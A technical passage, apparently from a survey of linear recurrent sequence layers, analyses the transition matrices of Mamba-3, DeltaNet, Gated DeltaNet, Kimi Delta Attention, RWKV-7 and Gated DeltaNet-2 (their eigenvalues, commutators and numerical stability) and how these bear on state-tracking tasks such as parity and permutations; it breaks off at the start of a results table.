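The criterion requires one basis that works on all texts. If the basis can depend on the text so far, the difference between Mamba and DeltaNet seems to disappear.

Suppose that every transition has an inverse, and let Q_t be the product of all the transitions so far:

Q_t = A_t A_{t−1} … A_1.

Now describe the memory by h̃_t = Q_t⁻¹h_t instead of h_t. Substituting the layer's update gives

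h̃_t = Q_t⁻¹(A_t h_{t−1} + b_t) = (Q_t⁻¹A_tQ_{t−1}) h̃_{t−1} + Q_t⁻¹b_t.

Since Q_t = A_tQ_{t−1}, the matrix in brackets is the identity, and the layer becomes

h̃_t = h̃_{t−1} + Q_t⁻¹b_t,  y_t = C_tQ_t h̃_t.

The outputs are exactly the same as before. The transition is now the identity at every token, so it trivially has a fixed eigenbasis.

A matrix state can be rewritten in the same way. Its transitions multiply on the right, so the accumulated product is P_t = A_1A_2 … A_t and the new state is S̃_t = S_tP_t⁻¹. The write v_t k_tᵀ becomes v_t k̃_tᵀ, where k̃_t = (P_t⁻¹)ᵀk_t, and the query q_t becomes P_tq_t. DeltaNet then has the additive form of linear attention.

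Rochau concludes from this that non-commuting transitions rule out a fixed eigenbasis but do not, on their own, show that a model can compute something impossible for a diagonal model whose reads and writes may depend on the whole text.

That proviso is a large one, because in the original layer b_t and C_t depend on the current token and at most a few before it, while their replacements, Q_t⁻¹b_t and C_tQ_t, can depend on every token so far. In a small example from Rochau, the state lies in a plane, and token t rotates it by an angle x_t and always writes (1, 0). After the rewriting, the write is (cos Θ_t, −sin Θ_t), where Θ_t is the sum of all the angles up to token t, so a write that was constant now depends on all the text up to that point.

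If reads may use the whole text, a model doesn't need a memory, because a read could compute the output directly from the text and ignore the state. A classification that allowed this would no longer separate recurrent layers by how they handle their memory. Choosing a different moving basis doesn't avoid the problem. Rochau proves that, when the transitions are invertible, any moving basis that makes them diagonal must equal Q_t apart from a fixed starting basis and a rescaling of each coordinate.

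The rewritten coordinates also mean something different for each text. The vector Q_t⁻¹b_t is what the memory would have had to contain before the first token in order to contain b_t now. The first coordinate of h̃_t therefore measures content at the start of the text, and what that content corresponds to now depends on every transition since.

With the earlier matrices M and M′, one unit of the first coordinate corresponds to (0.375, −0.125) in the original state if a text applies M and then M′, but to (0.375, −0.25) if it applies M′ and then M. A researcher who gathered texts on which this coordinate is large would therefore be comparing different quantities. *SHiPPO* (2026), which studies memories that store a history as polynomial coefficients, reports a similar result in continuous time. When the transitions depend on the input, the moving basis does too, and in general no fixed decomposition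 works for all inputs.

### Why erasing breaks the rewriting

The inverse of Q_t may be unusable in practice. When a delta-rule layer erases a key with write strength β = 0.9, its transition shrinks the component along the key to a tenth of its size and leaves perpendicular components unchanged. The transition's condition number, the ratio of its largest to smallest stretching factor, is therefore 10. Three erasures of the same key leave a thousandth of the original content, so Q_t has a condition number of 1,000. With β = 1, the layer deletes the content completely, so Q_t has no inverse.

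Large condition numbers matter because computers round numbers. Suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8) and the memory holds one unit of content along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the key. Eight erasures with β = 0.9 leave this content unchanged. At the eighth erasure, the layer also writes one new unit along the key. The original state now contains one unit in each direction, which is easy to store.

In the rewritten state, the new unit has to be 100 million times larger to make up for the eight erasures. The exact state is (60,000,000.8, 79,999,999.4). Standard 32-bit numbers are spaced 4 apart near 60 million and 8 apart near 80 million, so the computer stores (60,000,000, 80,000,000). When the layer reads this state, it recovers the new content but none of the old content.

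Undoing the decay accumulated over a long text produces enormous numbers, even when every transition is diagonal, so Rochau's software applies this kind of rewriting to one short chunk of text at a time.

### Mamba-3's accumulated rotations

A moving basis causes no numerical trouble if both it and its inverse stay within fixed bounds. In the theory of differential equations, smooth changes of coordinates with this property are called Lyapunov transformations. Martin (1966) gave conditions under which the accumulated solution of a linear system, the continuous counterpart of Q_t, is a Lyapunov transformation. Rotations satisfy both bounds because they never change the length of a vector, but erasures violate the bound on the inverse.

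Lahoti and colleagues use this property to run Mamba-3 efficiently. In each plane, let Θ_t = φ_1 + … + φ_t be the total angle so far. Take Q_t = R(Θ_t), which accumulates only the rotations and leaves the decay in the transition. The inverse is simply the rotation back, R(−Θ_t). Because angles add,

R(−Θ_t) ρ_tR(φ_t) R(Θ_{t−1}) = ρ_tI,

and the update for the plane becomes

h̃_t = ρ_t h̃_{t−1} + R(−Θ_t)b_t,  y_t = C_tR(Θ_t) h̃_t.

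The transition is now a scalar decay, as in Mamba-2, so Mamba-3 can reuse Mamba-2's fast algorithm. In the earlier example, two tokens took a state from (1, 0) to (0, 0.72). The rewritten state is (0.72, 0), and the read applies the accumulated 90-degree turn to recover (0, 0.72).

This rewriting is numerically stable at any length of text because a rotation has a condition number of 1. The layer needs to keep only one running angle per plane. A write at token i and a read at token t interact through Θ_t − Θ_i, the rotation accumulated between them.

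Many transformers use a simpler version, called rotary position embedding, which rotates keys and queries by angles proportional to their positions in the text. In Mamba-3, the angles also depend on the text's content. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) relates rotary embeddings in linear attention to rotations in the transition of a recurrent model. Karuvally and colleagues likewise split AUSSM's accumulated angles between its reads and writes. For a text of L tokens, this reduces the memory needed for parallel computation from on the order of L² numbers to on the order of 2L.

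Rochau notes that the released Mamba-3 code computes with the rewritten state, so the rewriting affects anyone who inspects a running model. Two texts can produce the same numbers in that state but different accumulated angles, and the layer may then respond differently to the same next token. Rotating each plane's vector forward by Θ_t recovers the state in the fixed coordinates, where the same numbers mean the same thing on every text. Each vector's length needs no correction.

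Delta-rule models have no equally compact summary of their past transitions. *Structured Linear CDEs* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that products of diagonal matrices stay diagonal, whereas products of transitions like DeltaNet's lose their simple structure. Combining such products takes as much computation as combining arbitrary matrices. With 128 key dimensions, joining the accumulated transitions of two stretches of text takes 128 multiplications if they are diagonal and about 2 million by the standard method if they are not. The non-diagonal product has 16,384 entries, compared with 64 angles for the rotations of a Mamba-3 state of the same width. A researcher can compute this matrix for a given text, and invert it if no token has erased a direction completely, but has to compute a new one for each text.

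## Transitions in DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7

A DeltaNet transition changes the state along only one direction, the key of the current token. Two such transitions commute only if their keys are parallel or perpendicular. Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and RWKV-7 each add decay to this update. A single decay factor for the whole state doesn't affect which transitions commute, but with separate factors for each key coordinate, even two tokens with the same key can have transitions that don't commute.

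### The delta rule as a gradient step

A memory S recalls the value v at the key k correctly if Sk = v. Yang and colleagues measure the recall error at token t by

L(S) = ½‖Sk_t − v_t‖².

The gradient of this error with respect to S is (Sk_t − v_t)k_tᵀ. DeltaNet takes one step against the gradient, with the write strength β_t as the step length:

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t(S_{t−1}k_t − v_t)k_tᵀ.

Collecting the terms that contain the old state gives the transition and the write:

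S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

The same rule, known in signal processing as least mean squares, dates from 1960. In DeltaNet, the rule trains the memory as the model processes the text, using one training example per token.

Additive linear attention also takes a gradient step, but on the loss −v_tᵀSk_t. The gradient is −v_t k_tᵀ, which doesn't depend on S, so the layer writes the same update whatever the memory already contains. The delta rule writes less as the recall error shrinks, and nothing if the memory already returns v_t.

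Suppose the memory holds the value (5, 2) at the key (1, 0), and the next token has the value (1, 7), the key (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1. Reading the new key from the old memory returns (3, 1.2), so the delta rule adds the difference, (−2, 5.8), at that key. The new key then returns exactly (1, 7), whereas an additive memory would return (4, 8.2). However, the update can damage older items whose keys overlap with the new one. In this example, the old key now returns (3.8, 5.48) instead of (5, 2).

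### The current key is the special direction

When k has length 1, the matrix kkᵀ sends k to itself and every perpendicular vector to zero. The transition I − βkkᵀ therefore multiplies k by 1 − β and leaves everything perpendicular to k unchanged. In a key space with 128 dimensions, one eigenvalue is 1 − β and the other 127 are 1. Together, k and any 127 linearly independent vectors perpendicular to it form an eigenbasis.

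DeltaNet computes β_t with a sigmoid, so 1 − β_t lies between 0 and 1. Each token determines both a single direction to shrink and how much to shrink it. In Mamba-1, a token instead changes the decay of every mode in a channel together, in fixed ratios.

Keys need a length close to 1 for the update to be stable. The transition multiplies the content stored along a key k by 1 − β‖k‖². If the key has length 2 and β = 0.9, this factor is −2.6, so each repetition of the key would multiply the stored content by 2.6 and reverse its sign.

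*Toward More Expressive yet Scalable RNNs* (Yang, 2025) describes Longhorn, an alternative that avoids this problem. Longhorn solves exactly for the state that best balances a small recall error against a small change to the memory, instead of taking a gradient step. The special direction is still the current key, but the factor along it is 1/(1 + β‖k‖²), which is between 0 and 1 for keys of any length.

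### When two DeltaNet transitions commute

Rochau's criterion for a fixed eigenbasis requires every pair of transitions to commute. Take two transitions A = I − βkkᵀ and A′ = I − β′k′k′ᵀ, and let c = k·k′ be the overlap of their keys. When we multiply out AA′ and A′A, all the terms cancel except those that contain both keys:

AA′ − A′A = ββ′(kkᵀk′k′ᵀ − k′k′ᵀkkᵀ) = ββ′c(kk′ᵀ − k′kᵀ).

To find the size of this commutator, write k′ = ck + √(1 − c²)u, where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to k. Then

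kk′ᵀ − k′kᵀ = √(1 − c²)(kuᵀ − ukᵀ).

The last bracket is a quarter turn in the plane of the two keys and zero in every direction perpendicular to that plane. A quarter turn preserves length, so the most that the commutator can stretch any vector, its spectral norm, is

ββ′|c|√(1 − c²).

If θ is the angle between the keys, this equals ½ββ′|sin 2θ|. For nonzero write strengths, it is zero only when the keys are parallel or perpendicular, and it peaks at ½ββ′ when they are 45 degrees apart. The matrices M and M′ of the previous section have β = 0.5 and keys 45 degrees apart, so the formula gives the 0.125 in their commutator.

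In 128 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.09, so the commutator norm for two unrelated keys would be at most about 0.09. Reversing the order of two such tokens has little effect, but their transitions still don't commute, so they have no exact shared eigenbasis.

The off-diagonal entries of kkᵀ cause the mixing. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes, in a comparison table, a form of Longhorn that keeps only the diagonal, which holds the squared entries of the key. Each number in the state then decays separately and the eigenbasis is fixed again, but the layer can no longer erase along a direction that isn't aligned with a coordinate axis.

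### Keys 60 degrees apart

Let the keys be k = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart, and let β = β′ = 1, so that each token completely erases what the memory holds at its key. The transitions are

A with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and A′ with rows (0.75, −0.433) and (−0.433, 0.25).

A and A′ each have eigenvalues 0 and 1. When k comes before k′ in a text, the model multiplies the state by AA′, which has rows (0, 0) and (−0.433, 0.25). The opposite order gives A′A, with rows (0, −0.433) and (0, 0.25). The commutator AA′ − A′A has rows (0, 0.433) and (−0.433, 0), so its norm is 0.433, which matches the formula.

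Whether an item survives can depend on the order. If a row of the state is (1, 0) and A comes first, A erases the row, and A′ then has nothing to act on. If A′ comes first, it turns the row into (0.75, −0.433), and A then erases only the first coordinate, which leaves (0, −0.433).

The product has eigenvalues 0 and 0.25, whichever factor comes first. The 0.25 is the squared overlap of the two keys and isn't an eigenvalue of either factor. More than 0.25 of some content's length can survive the product. For example, AA′ sends the row (0, 1), which has length 1, to (−0.433, 0.25), which has length 0.5. The eigenvalue 0.25 would give the long-run rate of decay only if the text kept repeating the same two keys.

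A third erasure, with a key at 120 degrees, gives a product with eigenvalues 0 and −0.125. A row along (−0.866, −0.5) becomes an eighth as long and points the opposite way, although no single erasure reverses any of its own eigenvectors.

In a larger key space, all the changes in these examples would happen in the plane of the keys, and content perpendicular to that plane would stay unchanged. Other keys would define a different plane.

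### Two reflections make a rotation

A write strength β above 1 removes more than the memory holds along the key, so what remains has the opposite sign. At β = 2, the factor along the key is −1, and the transition is a reflection. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi and colleagues (2024) used this to extend the eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without adding computation to training or inference.

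With the same two keys and β = 2, the transitions become

H with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and H′ with rows (0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, −0.5).

Their product HH′ has rows (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.866, −0.5). It turns every row of the state by 120 degrees, which is twice the angle between the keys. The reverse product, H′H, turns them by 120 degrees the other way. Each reflection has real eigenvalues, −1 and 1, but the rotation's eigenvalues are complex.

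Mamba-3 rotates in the same planes on every text. Here, the two keys define the plane, so rotations by different pairs of keys generally don't commute.

### Gated DeltaNet decays the whole state at once

DeltaNet is slow to clear its memory, because each token erases along only one direction. Yang points out that erasing everything takes as many tokens as the key space has dimensions. Mamba-2 has the opposite limitation, since it can shrink the whole state in one step but cannot remove a single item. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two:

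S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

The decay gate α_t is a single number between 0 and 1 for each head. The layer first shrinks the state and then corrects the value that the shrunken state returns.

Yang's talk compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Adding the gate to DeltaNet lowered perplexity from 17.72 to 16.42 and raised the average score on recall tests from 26.2 to 30.6. Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 16.56 and a recall score of 29.8. The decay gate therefore accounts for most of the improvement over DeltaNet, and the delta rule adds a smaller gain over Mamba-2.

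Gated DeltaNet's transition has eigenvalue α(1 − β) along the key and α in every direction orthogonal to it. Multiplying by α doesn't change the eigenvectors, so they are the same as DeltaNet's. For two tokens, the commutator is αα′ times DeltaNet's, so as long as both gates are positive, two transitions commute exactly when they would in DeltaNet. With gates of 0.9, the commutator norm in the 60-degree example falls from 0.433 to 0.351. The products AA′ and A′A shrink by the same factor, so relative to the memory that remains, token order matters as much as in DeltaNet.

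Over a longer stretch of text, the gates factor out completely, as Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, point out:

A_1A_2 … A_T = (α_1α_2 … α_T)(I − β_1k_1k_1ᵀ) … (I − β_Tk_Tk_Tᵀ).

The product of the gates decays every direction in the head equally, as in Mamba-2. Any further change to a particular direction depends on the keys and their order.

Liu, Hu and colleagues use this separation to extend Gated DeltaNet to longer texts in *SpectralShift* (2026). They measure forgetting by the singular values of the accumulated product, which are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. In the 60-degree example, the singular values are 0 and 0.5. Each singular value is the product of the gates times a singular value of the key part. They note that the key part is harder to adjust because it depends on the keys as well as on the eigenvalues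 of the single steps, so they rescale only the weights that produce α. A model they extended to 32,000 tokens scored 45.8% on a long-context test at that length, compared with 40.6% for ordinary continued training.

The gate is also a good predictor of how long errors last. A delta-rule transition acts on an error in the state exactly as it acts on stored content. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) stored the states of Qwen3.8-27B at low precision and measured how the rounding errors accumulated. Across 2,304 heads, the correlation between the half-life implied by the gate and the accumulated error was about 0.80. The gate alone therefore gives a good indication of which heads retain content longest, but it cannot distinguish directions within a head.

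### Kimi Delta Attention decays each key coordinate separately

Kimi Delta Attention, from *Kimi Linear* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the single gate with a vector α_t, which has one retention factor for each key coordinate:

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses the same orientation for the state and notes that the update reduces to Gated DeltaNet's when all entries of α_t are equal.

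The decay shrinks the state along fixed axes, and the delta rule shrinks it along the key. Siems and colleagues calculate the commutator of these two factors. The entry in row i and column j of (I − βkkᵀ)Diag(α) − Diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ) is

βk_ik_j(α_i − α_j).

It is nonzero whenever the key has nonzero entries in two coordinates that decay at different rates. The transition is then no longer symmetric, and the content it erases no longer points along the key.

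With k = (1, 1)/√2, β = 1 and α = (0.9, 0.6), the transition matrix has rows (0.45, −0.45) and (−0.3, 0.3). A row of the state along the key, (1, 1), becomes (0.15, −0.15), so it is only partly erased. A row along (2, 3) becomes zero, because the decay first turns it into (1.8, 1.8), which points along the key, and the delta rule then erases it. A row along (1, −1) keeps its direction and shrinks to 0.75 of its length. The eigenvectors for rows of the state are therefore (2, 3) and (1, −1), and the first depends on the gates as well as the key.

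The eigenvalues, 0 and 0.75, are still real. This holds for every Kimi Delta Attention transition with positive gates, and Siems and colleagues prove it by a change of scale. Let D = Diag(α) and H = I − βkkᵀ, and let D^{1/2} hold the square roots of the gates. Then

D^{−1/2}(DH)D^{1/2} = D^{1/2}HD^{1/2}.

The right-hand side is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues and an eigenbasis. DH is the same matrix in a rescaled basis, so it has the same eigenvalues and also has an eigenbasis. The rescaling depends on one token's gates and generally differs for the next token, so the proof doesn't establish whether several tokens can share an eigenbasis.

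The transitions of two tokens with the same key always commute in Gated DeltaNet, but may not in Kimi Delta Attention. For example, if both tokens have k = (1, 1)/√2 and β = 1, and their gates are (0.9, 0.6) and then (0.6, 0.9), the two transitions turn the row (1, 0) into (0.3375, −0.3375). Applying them in the opposite order gives (0.225, −0.225), which is a third shorter.

Siems and colleagues also studied gates that can be negative. For example, the gate Diag(−1, 1) reflects the first coordinate, and a delta-rule step with β = 2 and k = (1, 1)/√2 is another reflection. Together they rotate the state by 90 degrees in a single token. Negative gates make complex eigenvalues possible because the square roots in the proof above are no longer real. Complex eigenvalues require both a negative gate and β above 1, and one transition can have at most one complex pair. At 1.3 billion parameters,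 the resulting model performed about as well on language as ordinary Kimi Delta Attention.

### RWKV-7 separates the key it erases from the key it writes

RWKV-7 also has a decay for each key coordinate, and it makes the strength of erasure a vector as well. Peng and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their transition reads diag(w_t) − κ̂_tᵀ(a_t ⊙ κ̂_t). With column vectors, the full update is

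S_t = S_{t−1}(Diag(w_t) − κ̂_t(a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)ᵀ) + v_t k̃_tᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer computes all of the following from the current token and the one before it:

- w_t is the decay, with one factor between about 0.545 and 1 for each key coordinate
- κ̂_t is the removal key, scaled to length 1, at which the layer reads the old content
- a_t is the in-context learning rate, with one number between 0 and 1 for each key coordinate, which sets how much of that content the layer removes from each column
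- k̃_t is the replacement key, at which the layer writes the new value v_t.

Both keys come from the same vector, but a learned multiplier rescales each coordinate of the removal key, so the layer can erase at one address and write at another. In trained models, the multipliers range from about −5.3 to 9.4. If the shared vector is (1, 1) and the multipliers are 1 and −1, the removal key points along (1, −1), at right angles to the shared vector.

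A change of scale again shows that a single transition has real eigenvalues. Peng and colleagues write the transition as Diag(w) − κ̂κ̂ᵀDiag(a), multiply it on the left by Diag(a)^{1/2} and on the right by the inverse of that matrix, and obtain

Diag(w) − uuᵀ, with u = Diag(a)^{1/2}κ̂.

This matrix is symmetric. Its eigenvalues are below 1 because every decay factor is below 1. They are above 0.545 − 1 = −0.455 because every decay factor is above 0.545 and u has length less than 1. At most one eigenvalue is negative, because uuᵀ subtracts along only one direction. An eigenvalue can be negative because RWKV-7 calculates the removal from the undecayed state. For example, if w is 0.6 in every coordinate and a is 0.9, the factor along the removal key is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3.

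As in Kimi Delta Attention, repeating the key doesn't guarantee that the transitions commute. Let κ̂ = (1, 1)/√2 and let a approach its upper limit of 1 in both coordinates. Decays of (0.9, 0.6) then give a transition with rows (0.4, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.1), and decays of (0.6, 0.9) give one with rows (0.1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.4). Their commutator has rows (0, −0.3) and (0.3, 0). The removal key and a are the same at both tokens, so the transitions fail to commute only because the decay changes.

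### RWKV-7 transitions that shrink separately can grow together

A DeltaNet transition with β between 0 and 2 can't increase the length of a row, so a product of such transitions can't either. The same is true of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention with gates between 0 and 1. In RWKV-7, eigenvalues between −1 and 1 don't guarantee this, because the eigenvectors may not be perpendicular.

Consider two tokens whose decays are all 0.95. At one token, κ̂ = (0.5, −0.866) and a = (1, 0), so the transition has rows (0.70, 0) and (0.433, 0.95). At the other, κ̂ = (0.866, −0.5) and a = (0, 1), so it has rows (0.95, 0.433) and (0, 0.70). Both transitions have eigenvalues 0.70 and 0.95, so repeating either one makes any content fade. But their product has an eigenvalue of about 1.12, so applying the pair a hundred times multiplies some content by more than 100,000. The entries of a can approach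 0 and 1 but not reach them, and values close enough give the same kind of growth.

Peng and colleagues prove that products stay bounded if a is the same at every token. Their proof uses a change of scale that depends only on a, so when a is constant, the scaling after one token cancels the scaling before the next. This leaves a product of symmetric matrices that can only shrink what they act on. The scalings don't cancel if a varies, but Peng and colleagues report no problems with varying a in practice, and kept it because it makes the model more expressive.

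Much longer texts do cause problems. In *SANE*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a 400-million-parameter RWKV-7 model on texts thousands of times longer than the 4,096 tokens it was trained on. Near 20 million tokens, the state's norm exceeded 10¹⁹ and the calculation then overflowed. The growth was concentrated in a few places, while most of the state remained small. Lin and colleagues suggest that repeated writes and amplification by the transitions outweigh decay in a few directions.

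They don't measure the two causes separately, but writes alone are an unlikely explanation. If the transitions never amplified anything, 20 million writes would have to average at least 5 × 10¹¹ in size to produce such a state. Amplification by transitions that don't commute is more plausible. However, the example of two alternating tokens shows only that such amplification is possible.

### Gated DeltaNet-2 erases and writes with different gates

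In DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, β sets both how much old content the layer removes and how much of the new value it writes. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, argue that these are separate decisions. Removal concerns the coordinates of the key, and writing concerns the coordinates of the value. Their layer uses an erase gate b_t with one entry for each key coordinate, and a write gate g_t with one entry for each value coordinate:

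S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)(I − (b_t ⊙ k_t)k_tᵀ) + (g_t ⊙ v_t)k_tᵀ.

The update equals Kimi Delta Attention's if every entry of both gates is β_t.

The erase gate determines which key coordinates the layer uses to read old content. Suppose there is no decay, k = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, 0). A row (0, 1) stays unchanged, because the gate is zero for the second coordinate. A row (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48), because the layer reads 0.6 from it and subtracts 0.6 times the key. A row along the key is multiplied by 0.64. In general, this factor is 1 − Σ b_i k_i², so the effective write strength is the average of the erase gate, weighted by the squared entries of the key.

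RWKV-7 reads the old content at the unscaled removal key and subtracts it along a copy of that key rescaled by its vector of rates. Gated DeltaNet-2 instead reads at a rescaled key and subtracts along the unscaled key, the direction in which it also writes the new value.

The change-of-scale argument also applies to Gated DeltaNet-2, so each transition has real eigenvalues when its gates are positive. But two transitions with different erase gates may not commute, even if they share the same key and there is no decay. For example, with k = (1, 1)/√2 and erase gates (1, 0) and (0, 1), the commutator has rows (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25).

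The write gate doesn't appear in the transition, so it has no effect on eigenvalues or commutators. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore extend only the erase gate to the range from 0 to 2 to allow negative eigenvalues. Their model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, had better overall results than Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. Its advantage was largest when it had to retrieve one of several competing items from a long text.

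The table compares the transitions when β and all entries of a and b are between 0 and 1, and the decay factors are positive and at most 1.

| Model | Transition | Eigenvalues of one transition | Do two transitions with the same key commute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | I − βkkᵀ | 1 − β along the key, 1 elsewhere | always |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ) | α(1 − β) along the key, α elsewhere | always |
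| Kimi Delta Attention | Diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ) | real, from 0 to 1 | not in general |
| RWKV-7 | Diag(w) − κ̂(a ⊙ κ̂)ᵀ | real, from −0.455 to 1, at most one negative | not in general |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | Diag(α)(I − (b ⊙ k)kᵀ) | real, from 0 to 1 | not in general |

### The value coordinates never mix

All these transitions multiply the state on the right, so they mix key coordinates, but each value row evolves independently. Content in the seventh value coordinate, for example, stays there until the layer erases it. Given the keys, the gates and the seventh entry of every value vector, we could track that row through a whole text without computing the other 127 rows.

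The separation is exact, but it doesn't make the value coordinates meaningful. The same transition acts on every row, so no value coordinate has its own decay rate. The separation also holds in any other basis for the values. If R rotates the value space, then (RS)A = R(SA), so rotating before the transition gives the same result as rotating afterwards. The recurrence therefore gives no reason to prefer one basis over another.

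The write gate of Gated DeltaNet-2 does give a reason, because it multiplies each value coordinate separately, as Qwen's output gate does.

Yao and colleagues found that in trained Qwen states, a few key coordinates and a few value coordinates held much larger numbers than the rest, and that these differences persisted over 2,048 generated tokens. The largest key coordinate was about 10 times the size of the median one, and the largest value coordinate about 19 times. A large value coordinate keeps its content from one token to the next, but a large key coordinate may stay large while its content changes, because each transition can move content into it from other key coordinates.

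## What non-commuting transitions can compute

A fixed eigenbasis makes a memory easier to describe but limits what it can track. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two moves the ball to third place, while doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to second place. A layer whose transitions commute multiplies its old content by the same matrix in both cases.

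In this kind of problem, called state tracking, a text lists updates to a system and the model has to work out the result. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the examples of a program that swaps entries of an array, a story in which people trade coins, and a chess game recorded as pairs of squares. Sometimes the order of the updates doesn't matter. To tell whether a light is on, a model only needs to track whether someone has flipped the switch an odd or even number of times, a task known as parity. Order does matter in harder cases, such as the cups, which gives designers a reason to accept eigenvectors that change with the token.

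### Why a layer with a fixed eigenbasis loses the order

The standard model of such a system is a finite automaton. It has a finite list of configurations and, for each possible token, a rule that gives the next configuration. A linear layer can reproduce any automaton exactly. Give each configuration q its own unit vector e_q, start the state at the vector of the starting configuration, write nothing afterwards, and let each token select the transition

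A = Σ_q e_{next(q)} e_qᵀ.

Multiplying e_q by this matrix gives the vector of the next configuration.

In *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models*, Terzić and colleagues prove that if the transitions of such a layer share an eigenbasis, the layer can emulate only automata whose final state doesn't depend on the order of their inputs. In the shared eigenbasis, the layer's final state is its starting state multiplied by a series of diagonal matrices, whose product is the same in any order.

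The proof assumes that the layer carries all its information in the transitions and writes nothing. Writes can restore some dependence on order, because each write passes only through the transitions that come after it. For example, if every token is "on" or "off", a layer could have a transition of zero at each token and write 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Its transitions all commute, but its state always records the latest command.

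Stacking layers also helps. Terzić and colleagues compared two automata with 60 configurations each, like a switch next to a dial with 30 positions. In one automaton, every "move" token advances the dial by one step. In the other, flipping the switch reverses the direction of all later moves, so order matters. Two layers with fixed eigenbases can track the second automaton in principle. The first layer tracks the switch, and the second uses the first layer's output to turn the dial forwards or backwards. The second layer's transition therefore depends on the whole text so far, and Rochau's objection to claims about what diagonal models cannot compute relies on this dependence.

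In practice, models didn't learn this well. Terzić and colleagues trained layers with complex-valued diagonal transitions on texts of up to 90 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 600. Without writes, the best layer scored 100% on the automaton in which order doesn't matter and 8% on the one in which it does. With writes and a nonlinear readout, the scores were 82% and 61%, and adding layers did not help on longer texts. A single layer that blends learned dense matrices, which need not commute, scored 100% on both.

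Merrill and colleagues prove that S4, Mamba and similar models with a fixed number of layers cannot track arbitrary swaps of five cups through texts of every length. The proof relies on a widely held conjecture about circuits with fixed depth. Under this conjecture, such circuits cannot combine arbitrarily many rearrangements of five cups, although they can multiply any number of diagonal matrices. Three cups are easier because they are equivalent to a three-position dial with a reversing switch, so a model can break the problem into a chain of counting problems, which is impossible with five.

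### Three cups as reflections

A DeltaNet layer can swap two cups with a single transition if its write strength is allowed to reach 2. Let a row of the state mark the ball's position, so that (1, 0, 0) means the first cup. With the key k = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 and β = 2, the transition I − βkkᵀ has rows

(0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

The key (e₁ − e₂)/√2 gives a transition that exchanges the first two entries of the row and leaves the third unchanged. The key (e₂ − e₃)/√2 gives the transition with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which exchanges the last two entries. Each transition is a reflection that reverses the sign of the difference between the two entries it exchanges and leaves their sum unchanged.

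Applying the first swap and then the second turns the row (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and then (0, 0, 1). In the opposite order, the row stays at (1, 0, 0) and then becomes (0, 1, 0). The two keys are 120 degrees apart, so by the earlier formula the commutator has a norm of 1.73, close to the maximum of 2 for this write strength.

With DeltaNet's usual limit of β = 1, the first key would instead turn both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the layer would no longer store which of the two cups hides the ball. Transitions that don't commute are of little use for this task if they erase that information.

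Together, the two swaps move every ball to a new place. Their product, the matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), is a 120-degree rotation about the direction (1, 1, 1). No single DeltaNet transition can produce this rotation, because two of its eigenvalues are complex and DeltaNet's are all real. DeltaNet can apply one reflection at each token if a text describes the move as two swaps, but the layer needs two reflections at a single token if that token stands for the whole move.

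### Negative eigenvalues and non-commuting matrices

Parity and the cups are state-tracking problems, and many recurrent models fail at both for different reasons. Parity requires suitable eigenvalues, but its transition matrices can commute. A model can compute parity by storing a single number and multiplying it by −1 at every 1 and by 1 at every 0.

In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent model with finite precision can compute parity on texts of any length only if some transition has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. On a text containing only ones, a layer applies the same transition at every step. If all its eigenvalues are zero or positive, the state settles towards a limit or grows steadily, and beyond some length the stored numbers no longer distinguish odd counts from even ones. A layer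 could instead count the ones, but the count would eventually exceed the available precision.

The result holds whether or not transitions commute. Standard DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet have non-commuting transitions, but they cannot compute parity at every length because the eigenvalues of those transitions lie between 0 and 1.

Counting modulo 3 also doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, but negative eigenvalues aren't enough for it. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a single layer needs a transition with non-real eigenvalues. With more layers, a product of several transitions can have them instead. Mamba-3's transitions have non-real eigenvalues and still commute, and they can count modulo 3 by rotating the state a third of a turn at every 1. DeltaNet can count modulo 3 with two layers of reflections.

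The experiments fit this distinction. Grazzi and colleagues trained versions of Mamba and DeltaNet with the usual and the wider eigenvalue range on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 256. They scaled the scores so that random guessing gets 0%.

| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
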